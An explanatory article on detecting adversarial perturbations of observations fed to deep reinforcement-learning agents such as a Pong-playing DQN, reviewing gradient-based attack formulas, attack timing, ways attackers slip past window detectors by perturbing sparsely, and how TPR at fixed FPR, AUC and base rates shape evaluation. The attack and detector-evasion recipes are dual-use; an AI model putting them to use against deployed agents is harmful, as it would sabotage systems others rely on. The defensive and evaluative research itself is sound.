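# Detecting adversarial observations in deep reinforcement-learning agents at a fixed low false-positive rate

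## Reinforcement-learning agents, perturbed observations and detectors

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by scoring the outcomes and adjusting the program towards choices that score well. When a neural network makes those decisions, an attacker can often make the agent act badly by changing the network's input too slightly for a person to notice. A detector of adversarial observations runs alongside the agent and tries to flag altered inputs as they arrive. To evaluate a detector, researchers usually fix the share of ordinary inputs it may wrongly flag, commonly at 1%, and measure the share of altered inputs it catches. The same detector can catch nearly all the inputs altered by one kind of attack and almost none of those altered by another.

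### An agent playing Pong

Much of the work on this problem uses Atari 2600 games such as Pong. In the version documented on Farama's *Pong* page, the player controls the right paddle against a computer-controlled left one and has six actions. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, checked by hand what each action does and found that the six only move the paddle up, move it down or leave it still.

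The game is the environment. Its state is everything inside the emulator that determines what happens next, and the agent has no access to it. The agent receives an observation, built from the screen, and sends back an action. The emulator then moves the game on and returns a reward, which in Atari is the change in the score. One game from start to finish is an episode. Training pushes the agent towards a high return, the sum of the rewards from now until the episode ends, with later rewards counting for slightly less:

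$$R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the observation format that attack researchers later adopted. They converted each 210×160 colour frame to greyscale, shrank it, cropped it to 84×84 pixels and stacked the latest four frames to show how objects such as the ball were moving. The stack holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, and an attacker may be able to alter all of them slightly. Their agent chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between, so at the console's 60 frames a second it made fifteen decisions a second.

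The policy is the trained function that maps observations to actions. Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), in which a neural network takes the stack and outputs a Q-value for each action. The Q-value estimates the return from taking that action and playing well afterwards, and the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. Other training algorithms, such as A3C and TRPO, produce a network that outputs a probability for each action.

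Papers in this field often call the stack of frames the "state". The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a common simplification, which assumes that the observation reveals the environment's state. The formulas below also use $s$ for a clean observation, but the difference between state and observation matters once an attacker can alter what the agent receives from the game.

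### What the attacker changes

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the attack. The attacker shows the agent $\nu(s)$ instead of the true state $s$, where $\nu(s)$ must lie in a set $B(s)$ of permitted alterations. The agent draws its action $a$ from its policy $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$. The next state $s'$ and the reward still depend on the true state, with $s'$ drawn from $p(s'\mid s,a)$.

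The attacker cannot move the ball or edit the score, so all the harm has to come through the agent's own actions. Suppose the ball is dropping towards the bottom corner and the attacker alters the stack so that the policy's preferred action flips from "down" to "up". The paddle then moves up. Even if the attacker does nothing on the next step and the agent sees an accurate screen, the paddle is still too high to reach the ball.

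Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed policy and a fixed attacker together act as a single policy. An attacked agent therefore behaves like a different agent and reaches states the original would have avoided. This complicates detection, because a clean observation from the middle of an attacked episode may look unlike anything in the attack-free run used to calibrate the detector.

The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change one observation. Researchers measure the change by the largest change to any single value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), by Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) or by the sum of the absolute changes ($\ell_1$). The attack rate is the share of time steps at which the attacker alters the observation. A white-box attacker has the policy's weights, while a black-box attacker does not and usually attacks a substitute policy, hoping that the same perturbations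 will also work on the target policy.

The first attacks on reinforcement-learning policies date from 2017. In January, Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, applied adversarial examples, already familiar from image classification, to DQN agents, mainly to corrupt what the agent learns. In February, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies after training had finished, which is the setting in which a detector operates. They tested four Atari games and three training algorithms, and in many cases a change of at most 0.001 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. One step of an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004 on that scale, so saving the stack as an image would erase the attack. An attacker limited to changes that small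 therefore needs access to the array that enters the network.

Larger changes to fewer pixels can be visible and even intelligible. When Huang and colleagues let the attacker concentrate its perturbation budget on a few pixels of a Pong frame, the best perturbation was a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on one policy also reduced the performance of separately trained policies for the same game, though by less than the original policy's.

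Kos and Song, working on Pong independently of Huang's group, found that uniform random noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected their agent, while computed perturbations did serious damage at much lower levels. They also varied the timing of the attack, using perturbations of up to 0.001. Altering one frame in ten had little effect. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it for the frames in between worked as well as computing one for every frame. They then altered frames only when the agent's value estimate was high, which in Pong means it is about to score. This did far more harm than altering one frame in ten, although both altered a similar number of frames per episode (about 120 and 125), so a low attack rate alone is weak evidence that an attack is harmless.

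### Attack methods that take steps within a budget

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, tested detectors against six attack methods that cover most of the standard repertoire. The methods that work within a fixed budget start from a measure of how strongly the policy prefers an action, usually the cross-entropy loss

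$$J(s,a)=-\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

which is small when the policy gives action $a$ a high probability. An attacker who will settle for any wrong action takes $a^*$, the policy's favourite on the clean observation, and tries to raise $J(s,a^*)$. An attacker who wants one particular wrong action tries to lower the loss for that action instead. A DQN needs a small fix first, because a hard choice of the best action has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues passed the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities, and did so only to compute the attack.

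The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

$$s_{\text{adv}}=s+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_s J(s,a^*)\big)$$

The method changes every input value with a non-zero gradient by exactly $\epsilon$, the budget. It treats the network as linear near $s$. For a linear function with weights $w$, the best change within the budget is $\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$, which shifts the output by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. In the Atari case, up to 28,224 individually negligible changes all shift the output in the same direction. The effects of random changes mostly cancel, which is probably why Kos and Song needed so much more random noise to do the same damage.

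Huang and colleagues also adapted FGSM to other distances, with a budget of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ for Euclidean length and $\epsilon d$ for summed change, where $d$ is the number of input values. For the Atari stack and $\epsilon=0.001$, the summed-change budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. The summed-change version did the most damage in their tests at equal $\epsilon$.

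Iterative FGSM, which many papers call projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

$$s^{n+1}=\operatorname{clip}_\epsilon\!\big(s^n+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_s J(s^n,a^*))\big),\qquad s^0=s$$

The clip operation moves any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the budget. Recomputing the gradient at each step accounts for the network being only roughly linear.

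The momentum variant, MI-FGSM, replaces the latest gradient with a running total,

$$g^{n+1}=\mu\,g^n+\frac{\nabla_s J(s^n,a^*)}{\lVert\nabla_s J(s^n,a^*)\rVert_1},$$

and steps along the sign of $g^{n+1}$. The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier direction survives, which makes the path less erratic. The Nesterov variant, which Korkmaz adapted for reinforcement learning in 2020, computes each gradient at a point slightly further along the accumulated direction, so that the step anticipates where the momentum is about to carry it.

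### Attack methods that search for a small sufficient change

DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's method, and the Elastic Net method search for a small alteration that is just enough to change the action, rather than starting from a fixed perturbation budget.

DeepFool treats the boundaries between actions as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the preferred action changes. Write $f_a(s)$ for the network's raw output for action $a$ minus its output for $a^*$, which is negative as long as $a^*$ leads. The estimated distance to the boundary with $a$ is $|f_a(s)|/\lVert\nabla_s f_a(s)\rVert_2$. DeepFool finds the action for which this is smallest and adds

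$$\delta=\frac{|f_a(s)|}{\lVert\nabla_s f_a(s)\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla_s f_a(s).$$

Carlini and Wagner's method turns the search into an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{s_{\text{adv}}}\; c\cdot J(s_{\text{adv}})+\lVert s_{\text{adv}}-s\rVert_2^2$$

Here $J$ is a modified loss that falls as the policy more strongly prefers the attacker's target action. It usually stops falling once the target leads every other action by a margin $\kappa$, known as the confidence. A larger $\kappa$ moves the perturbed observation further into the region where the policy chooses the target action, and generally requires a larger perturbation. The constant $c$ sets the weight given to changing the action relative to keeping the perturbation small.

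The Elastic Net method adds a penalty on the summed change,

$$\min_{s_{\text{adv}}}\; c\cdot J(s_{\text{adv}})+\lambda_1\lVert s_{\text{adv}}-s\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert s_{\text{adv}}-s\rVert_2^2,$$

which drives many of the individual changes to zero and leaves a sparser perturbation.

The attacker sets $\epsilon$ in advance for FGSM and its relatives, whereas the size of the change in Carlini and Wagner's method results from the search and varies from one observation to the next. A detector study that uses both kinds of method has to report the distances the searches actually reached, so that readers can tell whether the attacks were of comparable size. FGSM needs only one gradient, while Kos and Song noted that optimisation-based attacks are much slower, often extremely slow for an agent that acts continuously. An emulator can be paused while the attacker computes, but Pong at full speed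 leaves about 67 milliseconds per decision.

### Hardening the policy instead

One defence is to make the policy itself robust, for example by training it on perturbed observations or by penalising it when a small change in input shifts its action probabilities. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys several such training strategies and lists detection alongside them.

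Early hardening methods did poorly. Zhang and colleagues cite a Pong agent whose score under attack rose from −21, the lowest possible, to −5, when the highest possible is 21. Newer methods do much better on some tasks. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walking and running bodies and recorded the lowest average score across several attacks. On the running task HalfCheetah, an ordinary agent scored 10,985 without an attacker and −51 under the worst attack. The stronger of their two hardened agents scored 4,647 under its worst attack, but its score without an attacker was 6,027, 45% below the ordinary agent's. On Walker2d, the hardened agent scored 5,604 without an attacker, close to the ordinary agent's 5,866, and 4,981 under its worst attack, compared with 337 for the ordinary agent. On Ant, where the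 observation has 111 values instead of 17, the hardened agent still dropped from 6,719 without an attacker to 2,757 under its worst attack.

Caution can also lower an agent's score when there is no attacker. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies an agent that keeps a list of the states it might truly be in and picks the action with the best worst case over that list, which requires a search at every decision. On a 5×5 grid with a prize and a bomb, and no attacker, about 70% of the agent's episodes reached the 1,000-step limit. Its median score was −788, compared with 7 for an ordinary agent. The grid is a harsh case because a one-cell alteration is large on such a small map. On a continuous version, the cautious agent scored 3.67 without an attacker, compared with 4.08 for the ordinary agent. Under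 an attack that reduced the ordinary agent's score to −20.75, the cautious agent scored 1.98.

Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker can observe. On the small grid, the agent's average score under attack fell from −159 to −435 when Venkatesh and colleagues let their attackers observe its list of possible states.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, against the strongest attacker, there may be no policy that is best in every state. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen work on detection because full robustness is difficult to achieve, and if some manipulation will always succeed, it is worth at least noticing it. A detector can also be added to an already trained policy without changing how that policy plays. However, it prevents nothing by itself, and somebody has to decide what to do after an alarm. Zhang and colleagues mention one earlier system in which a master agent detects the attacker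 and switches between several sub-policies.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a detection score for an observation or a sequence of observations, and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen propose a score that measures how the policy's loss changes near the observation. They run the agent without an attacker to estimate the score's mean and standard deviation, then flag any observation whose score is more than $t$ standard deviations from that mean. They choose $t$ to give the false-positive rate they will accept.

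Suppose a tester feeds a detector 1,000 perturbed observations and 10,000 clean ones, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of perturbed cases that the detector flags, here 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean cases that it flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The tester would report a TPR of 85% at 1% FPR. Each rate has its own denominator, so the mix of clean and perturbed cases in the test does not affect either rate.

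A looser threshold flags more clean and perturbed observations, which raises both the FPR and the TPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen perturbed observation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Random guessing also gives equal TPR and FPR, so at 1% FPR the chance level is a TPR of 1%, not the 50% that the AUC might suggest. A detector with a TPR of 10% at this FPR does ten times better than chance but still misses 90% of perturbed observations.

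## Deciding what counts as a detection

A result such as 85% TPR at 1% FPR depends on choices the tester makes before computing any score: what receives a verdict, which cases count as attacks, and which count as clean. Testers who choose differently can report very different rates for the same detector on the same recordings.

### Observations, windows and episodes

The decision unit is the input that receives one verdict, which can be a single observation, a window of steps or a whole episode. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen give each observation its own verdict. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector that does this for an Atari agent making fifteen decisions a second raises a false flag about every seven seconds.

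If false flags were independent, the probability that a clean episode of $T$ steps contains at least one would be

$$1-(1-p)^T,$$

where $p$ is the FPR per step. With $p=0.01$ and $T=1{,}000$ this is 99.996%. To keep the rate at 1% per episode, the detector would need a per-step FPR of about 0.001%, a thousand times stricter. An operator who stops the agent at the first alarm would find the 1% detector useless.

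In practice, false flags tend to come in runs, not independently. If the agent stacks the last four frames it received, consecutive observations share three of them, and an unusual arrangement on the screen usually lasts for several steps. The expected number of false flags is still ten per 1,000 steps, but they fall in fewer episodes. If each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another, runs last ten steps on average and about 64% of clean episodes contain a false flag. If runs average 100 steps, roughly 10% do. A tester who wants the episode rate has to measure it on clean episodes, because the per-step rate alone does not determine it.

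Correlation also weakens the obvious remedy, which is to wait for three flagged steps in a row:

| False flags on 1% of steps | Clean episodes with an alarm, if one flag is enough | Clean episodes with an alarm, if it takes three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.996% | 0.1% |
| In runs averaging ten steps | 64% | 56% |

The rule removes nearly all isolated false flags, but 81% of the runs in this example still reach three steps. The rule also makes the detector miss more attacks. A detector that independently catches 70% of perturbed observations has only a 34% chance of flagging all three observations in a three-step attack.

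Another option is to merge each unbroken run of flags into one detection. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) does this in a benchmark for detecting faults in reinforcement-learning agents. In the example with ten-step runs, merging turns 540 false flags an hour into about 54 false alarms.

Tekgul and Marchal (2021) used a much longer window in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their detector, AD³, looks for unusual sequences of actions. In Pong it skips the first 400 steps, then raises an alarm if its score is above the threshold for 90% of a 200-step window. It made no errors in Pong across five attacks and three training algorithms, but it could not raise an alarm until nearly 600 steps, or about 40 seconds, into the game. Attacked games of Breakout could end after 112 steps, so for that game they skipped only the first 60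 steps and shortened the window to at most 40, and the detector became less reliable. With a DQN agent, its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) was 0.7 for four of the attacks and 0.2 for the fifth.

Using whole episodes as the unit also leaves fewer cases. Tekgul and Marchal scored each setting over ten episodes. A detector with no false alarms in ten clean episodes could still have a true per-episode FPR as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

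In *Know Your Enemy*, Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion report that classifying time series instead of single steps raised accuracy from about 71% to about 98%. Their classifier has to tell a normal goalkeeper from a hostile one, whose strange movements confuse the policy of a simulated footballer trying to score. The footballer's observations are accurate throughout, unlike in attacks that alter pixels.

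Not all of that gain comes from classifying whole episodes instead of single steps. Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023), in a fuller account of the experiments, *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours*, used different classifiers for the two tasks. They used a random forest on single steps and an LSTM, a neural network that carries memory from step to step, on episodes. Hostile episodes were also longer, averaging 296 steps against 184 for the others. With equal numbers of episodes, a classifier that always answered "hostile" would be right on about 62% of steps but only 50% of episodes, so 71% on single steps is a weak result. The LSTM may also have used episode length as a clue.

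For use during play, Caulfield Curley and colleagues averaged the last 35 predictions and allowed a third verdict, "undecided". This version used the activations of the footballer's network and correctly identified 98.4% of hostile episodes, on average 36% of the way through. This is the best case for averaging, because a hostile goalkeeper is hostile at every step. If an attacker altered only one observation in ten, the nine clean ones would dilute the average.

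Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of averaging more cleanly, because they changed only the number of steps averaged. Their tests used sensor noise, sensor failures and stuck actuators rather than attacks. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised the AUC from 0.929 to 0.969. The average delay before the first flag rose from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

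Detection delays are hard to interpret without the per-step FPR. The thresholds in that study flagged about 5% of clean steps, and the delay was measured to the first flag after the fault began, whether or not the fault had caused it. At that rate, flags raised independently at random would give an average delay of about 20 steps, compared with 11 for the best detector across all severities.

### Perturbations that leave the action unchanged

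In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) compared the policy's response to the frame it received with its response to a predicted frame. They attacked half of all steps in five Atari games and counted a perturbed observation as a positive only if the perturbation changed the agent's action.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A tester has 1,000 clean and 1,000 perturbed observations. Of the perturbed ones, 600 change the action and 400 do not. The detector flags 580 of the 600, 120 of the 400, and 10 of the clean observations. The results depend on what the tester does with the 400:

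| The 400 ineffective perturbations | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as positives | 70.0% | 1.0% | 98.6% |
| Left out | 96.7% | 1.0% | 98.3% |
| Count as negatives | 96.7% | 9.3% | 81.7% |

Leaving out ineffective perturbations raises the TPR by 27 percentage points without any change to the detector. Counting them as negatives gives the same TPR but a much higher FPR, so the tester would have to tighten the threshold to bring the FPR back to 1%. A paper that counts only effective perturbations as positives therefore also needs to state whether it left out the others or counted them as negatives.

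Lin and colleagues excluded failed attempts because including them could make a detector look unreasonably good. Including them lowers the TPR in the example, but Lin and colleagues reported precision as well as recall (another name for the TPR), and precision rises with the share of positives. In the example, a detector that flags at random has a precision of 30% if the 400 failed attempts count as negatives and 50% if they count as positives.

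The best argument for counting only perturbations that change the agent's action is that the others don't affect the game. Without some requirement of success, an attacker could also "evade" any detector with perturbations too small to do anything. When Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen designed attacks to avoid their own detector, they found that less detectable perturbations changed the action less often, and they considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the attack's impact.

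A failed attack still shows that an attacker is present, and the next one may succeed, which is a reason to count every adversarial observation as a positive. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, measuring evasion by the share of 1,000 adversarial observations that a detector flags. This definition also keeps the positives the same when the tester changes the policy. If only successful attacks count, a more robust policy has fewer positives, and probably different ones, so TPRs for two policies are measured on different sets of perturbations.

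A changed action is also an imperfect sign of harm. Pong's six actions have only three effects, so a perturbation can switch the agent from one "up" action to the other without affecting the game. In continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers such as joint forces, almost any perturbation changes the action a little, so the tester has to decide how large a change counts.

The same problem arises with whole episodes. In Freeway, some of the attacks that Tekgul and Marchal tested changed as few as 20–30% of the agent's actions in an episode, and the agent still scored well. With two attacks on one agent, AD³ detected only five or six in ten episodes. Tekgul and Marchal counted the rest as misses, but someone who only wanted to detect attacks that ruin the agent's score might not count them.

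Counting only the perturbed observations that change the agent's action probably affects results most for FGSM, which takes its single step whether or not the action changes. The simplest solution is to report one TPR for all perturbed observations and another for those that change the action, along with the share that do.

### The attack rate

For a detector that judges each observation separately, the attack rate affects precision but does not directly affect the TPR or FPR. With a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 1%, 99% of flags are correct when the attacker alters half of all observations, as in the experiments of Lin and colleagues. At an attack rate of 1%, only 46% are correct, and at 0.1%, only 8% are.

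Detectors that use windows are more directly exposed to attacks that alter only some observations. Tekgul and Marchal designed AD³ for attacks that continue throughout an episode, and acknowledge that an attacker could avoid it by attacking less often. They add that this would make the attack less effective, but it may still do serious damage. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested two attacks on a DQN agent that normally scored 680 in the game BankHeist. With a quarter of observations altered, the agent scored 50 under one attack and 0 under the other. The lower rate made more difference to some defended agents. On RoadRunner, one scored 4,300 at the quarter rate and 240 when the attacker altered every observation. A test that alters every observation therefore provides little evidence of how well a window detector would catch an attack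 that alters a quarter of them.

The attack rate can be ambiguous when the agent stacks frames. Tekgul and Marchal point out that FGSM computes a perturbation for the whole stack, so the attacker has to rewrite frames already in the agent's memory. Other attacks alter only the incoming frame, which the agent then stores. If the stack holds the last four frames received, altering every fourth frame puts one altered frame in every stack, so the attack rate is 25% of frames but 100% of observations.

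### Clean observations after an attack

The tester also has to decide how to treat clean observations of situations the agent reached only because of the attack. Suppose the attacker alters 100 observations in a 1,000-step episode. A detector that flags 1% of observations in an attack-free run might flag 5% of the other 900, because the attack has led the agent into unusual situations. The tester could report an FPR of 1% or 5%, depending on whether the negatives come from the attack-free run or the attacked episode.

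Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen calibrate on an attack-free run, which contains none of these diverted observations. This makes the threshold easy to reproduce, but the resulting FPR may understate how often the detector flags clean observations once an attack has begun.

The right choice depends on what an alarm should mean. If it means "this observation has been altered", the diverted observations are negatives and flagging them is an error. If it means "someone is attacking this agent", a flag shortly after a perturbation may be correct, and the tester has to decide how long afterwards a flag still counts. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the second view and allows for attackers who switch on and off. Under certain conditions, its method detects such an attacker with high probability as the observation time goes to infinity,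 but this result doesn't establish how soon the alarm comes.

Taking the negatives from earlier in the same episode creates another problem, because a detector's score may drift as the episode goes on even if nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each score after a fault begins with the score at the same time step in a fault-free run from the same random seed. With this comparison, one detector's average AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.539. It had also separated late steps from early ones in fault-free episodes, with an AUC of 0.812. In Mittag and colleagues' later study, eight of fifteen detectors showed some false separation of this kind. Giving a detector access to the agent's actions had appeared to raise its AUC by 0.09 in a pilot with one policy, but the gain was 0.01 with matched time steps and ten policies per environment.

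Comparing faulty and fault-free runs at the same time step does not ensure that the agent is in the same situation in both, because the runs diverge once a fault affects its behaviour. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include the consequences of the fault in the comparison, which is reasonable for a general fault alarm. In a test of adversarial observations, however, a detector could score well by detecting that the agent was losing, without responding to the perturbations.

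A tester can separate the two effects in a simulator. At each attacked step, the tester scores both the perturbed observation and the clean one it replaced, with the same preceding history. The game state is identical in both cases, so any difference in the score comes from the perturbation.

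## Fixing the false-positive rate and setting the threshold

A detector needs a threshold to turn its score into a decision. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set theirs so that the detector flags 1% of clean observations, and they report their main results as the true-positive rate at that threshold. There are good statistical reasons to fix the false-positive rate, but 1% is a convention, and a detector set to 1% may flag noticeably more or less than 1% of clean observations in use.

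### Fixing one error and minimising the other

Moving the threshold trades false alarms against misses. In the 1930s the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed treating the two errors unequally. The tester caps the rate of one error and then, among all tests that respect the cap, picks the one that makes the other error rarest. With a cap $\alpha$ on false positives, the aim is

$$\max\ \mathrm{TPR}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{FPR}\le\alpha.$$

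Most classifiers are instead designed to minimise the overall error rate, as Tong, Feng and Li (2016) explain in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. That rate depends on the ratio of positives to negatives, so the best threshold does too. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which the scores of negatives and positives follow two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. A threshold 1.65 standard deviations above the centre of the negatives gives an FPR of 5% whatever the ratio. If positives are twice as common as negatives, the threshold with the fewest overall errors is 0.65 standard deviations above that centre, where the FPR is 25.7%.

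That threshold moves the other way when attacks are rare. If one observation in 1,000 is perturbed, the threshold that minimizes total errors in the same example is 4.45, and the detector then catches only 0.7% of perturbed observations.

Neyman and Pearson also proved which test is best for a given cap. It flags an observation $x$ when the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{perturbed})}{p(x\mid\text{clean})}$$

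is high enough. A defender can rarely compute this, because the numerator depends on the attack method and the attacker doesn't announce it. But the defender can still enforce the cap, because this takes only clean scores, and an agent can produce those in large numbers. One threshold then serves for every attack. If the TPR is 99% for one attack method and 70% for another, the gap cannot come from the tester having adjusted the threshold in between.

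The opposite convention is to fix the true-positive rate, usually at 95%, and report the false-positive rate. Mittag and colleagues include this measure in their fault benchmark, setting a separate threshold for each type of fault from the scores recorded under that fault. Such thresholds are fine for comparing scores afterwards, but an operator cannot set one before knowing what the attack will look like.

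### What false alarms cost

For an Atari agent, an FPR of 1% means about 540 false alarms an hour. If a backup controller takes over for one second after each alarm, and false alarms are independent, the backup would be in control about 14% of the time even with no attacker. To get one false alarm an hour, the operator would need an FPR of about 0.002%.

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, also falls as attacks become rarer. If $q$ is the attack rate, then

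$$\text{precision}=\frac{q\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{q\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-q)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

With a true-positive rate (TPR) of 90%, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% and an attack rate of one in 1,000, only 8% of alarms are real. Raising the TPR to 100% would increase that share only to 9%. With the TPR still at 90%, cutting the FPR to 0.1% would increase the share to 47%, and cutting it to about 0.01% would increase the share to 90%.

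Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each. If a detector caught all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged one ordinary record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. With a TPR of 70%, the figure would still be 58%. With an FPR of one in 1,000, it would be about 2% even if the detector caught all 20.

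Axelsson expected the person in charge of such a system to learn to ignore its alarms. He mentioned a piece of security lore that the best time to get past an electronic burglar alarm is during the working day, when staff are used to false alarms. His numbers were assumptions about a typical site, but his conclusion depends only on attacks being rare.

The calculation can be too pessimistic when attacks come in bursts. If an attacker perturbs every observation in one of 1,000 episodes, each 1,000 steps long, the attack rate is one in 1,000 and only 8% of flags are true positives. But the attacked episode has about 900 flags while the others average ten, so counting flags per episode easily identifies it. If the attacker instead spreads the same 1,000 perturbations evenly over all the episodes, each gains about one flag, which is very hard to notice.

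An operator who knows the attack rate and the price of each error can do without a cap. If a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, the expected cost per observation is

$$q\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,C_m+(1-q)\,\mathrm{FPR}\,C_f,$$

and the operator picks the threshold that makes this smallest. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) takes a similar approach for a road network in which an attacker falsifies traffic data to lengthen journeys. The detector is itself a reinforcement-learning agent. Its reward falls with the number of vehicles still on the road and drops by a fixed penalty for each false alarm, so training determines how often it raises one.

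Weighing the expected harm from false alarms and missed attacks is a better way to set the threshold when someone can estimate that harm. For most agents, though, nobody knows how often an attacker will strike, and the attacker can change the rate at will. The main advantage of capping the FPR is that it doesn't require an estimate of the attack rate, but it also lets a tester set a threshold without checking whether the alarms would be useful.

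### Where the 1% comes from

Reporting results at a low FPR predates detectors for reinforcement-learning agents. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) describe the practice as typical of many areas of computer security and argue for it in membership inference, which means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. A method that identifies a few people in a medical dataset with near certainty breaches their privacy, while one that is right slightly more than half the time about everybody achieves little. They therefore recommend plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic axes, which spread out the region of low FPRs, and summarising it by the TPR at an FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

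Work on agents is less strict and less uniform about the false-positive rate (FPR). *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, describes fixing the FPR as common practice for setting the threshold, and uses an FPR of 10%. The simulated car pulls into an emergency lane when the detector raises an alarm. If false alarms were independent across steps, about 98% of 40-step drives without an attacker would end that way. Because a stopped car does not crash, false alarms may account for some of the reported fall in crashes, particularly where the perturbations were small.

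The best practical argument for a 1% false-positive rate is that a tester can measure it. With 10,000 independent clean samples, the tester expects 100 false alarms, enough for a decent estimate. The same relative precision at 0.001% would take ten million samples, or about 185 hours of Atari play even if every step were independent.

A low FPR does not guarantee that alarms are trustworthy, either. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) object that reporting TPR at a very low FPR still ignores how rare members usually are. They require a precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member. At an FPR of 0.1%, this requires a TPR of at least 17%. By the same standard, a detector of adversarial observations with a TPR of 90% would need an FPR of about 0.5%, and a much lower one if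 fewer than one observation in ten is perturbed.

A tester with a particular use in mind should choose the false-positive rate based on how many false alarms are acceptable in that use. For a published comparison, 1% is reasonable because others have used it, but a reader with stricter needs will learn much more from the TPR at 0.1% and the whole ROC curve.

### What other metrics hide

The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. For any imperfect detector, more than half of the area comes from FPRs above 50%. If clean and perturbed scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, the AUC determines the TPR at any FPR:

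$$\mathrm{TPR}=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})-\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FPR})\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives:

| AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.95 sounds excellent, yet this detector misses half of perturbed observations at an FPR of 1%.

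Real scores may not follow bell curves, in which case the AUC is even less informative about the TPR at a low FPR. Suppose 5% of clean observations, perhaps those with explosions on the screen, score higher than any perturbed observation, and all other clean observations score lower. The AUC is 0.95, but the TPR at 1% FPR is zero. A detector with a lower AUC can do better at this FPR. If half of perturbed observations score above every clean one and the other half have the same score distribution as clean ones, the AUC is 0.75, but the TPR at 1% FPR is just over 50%.

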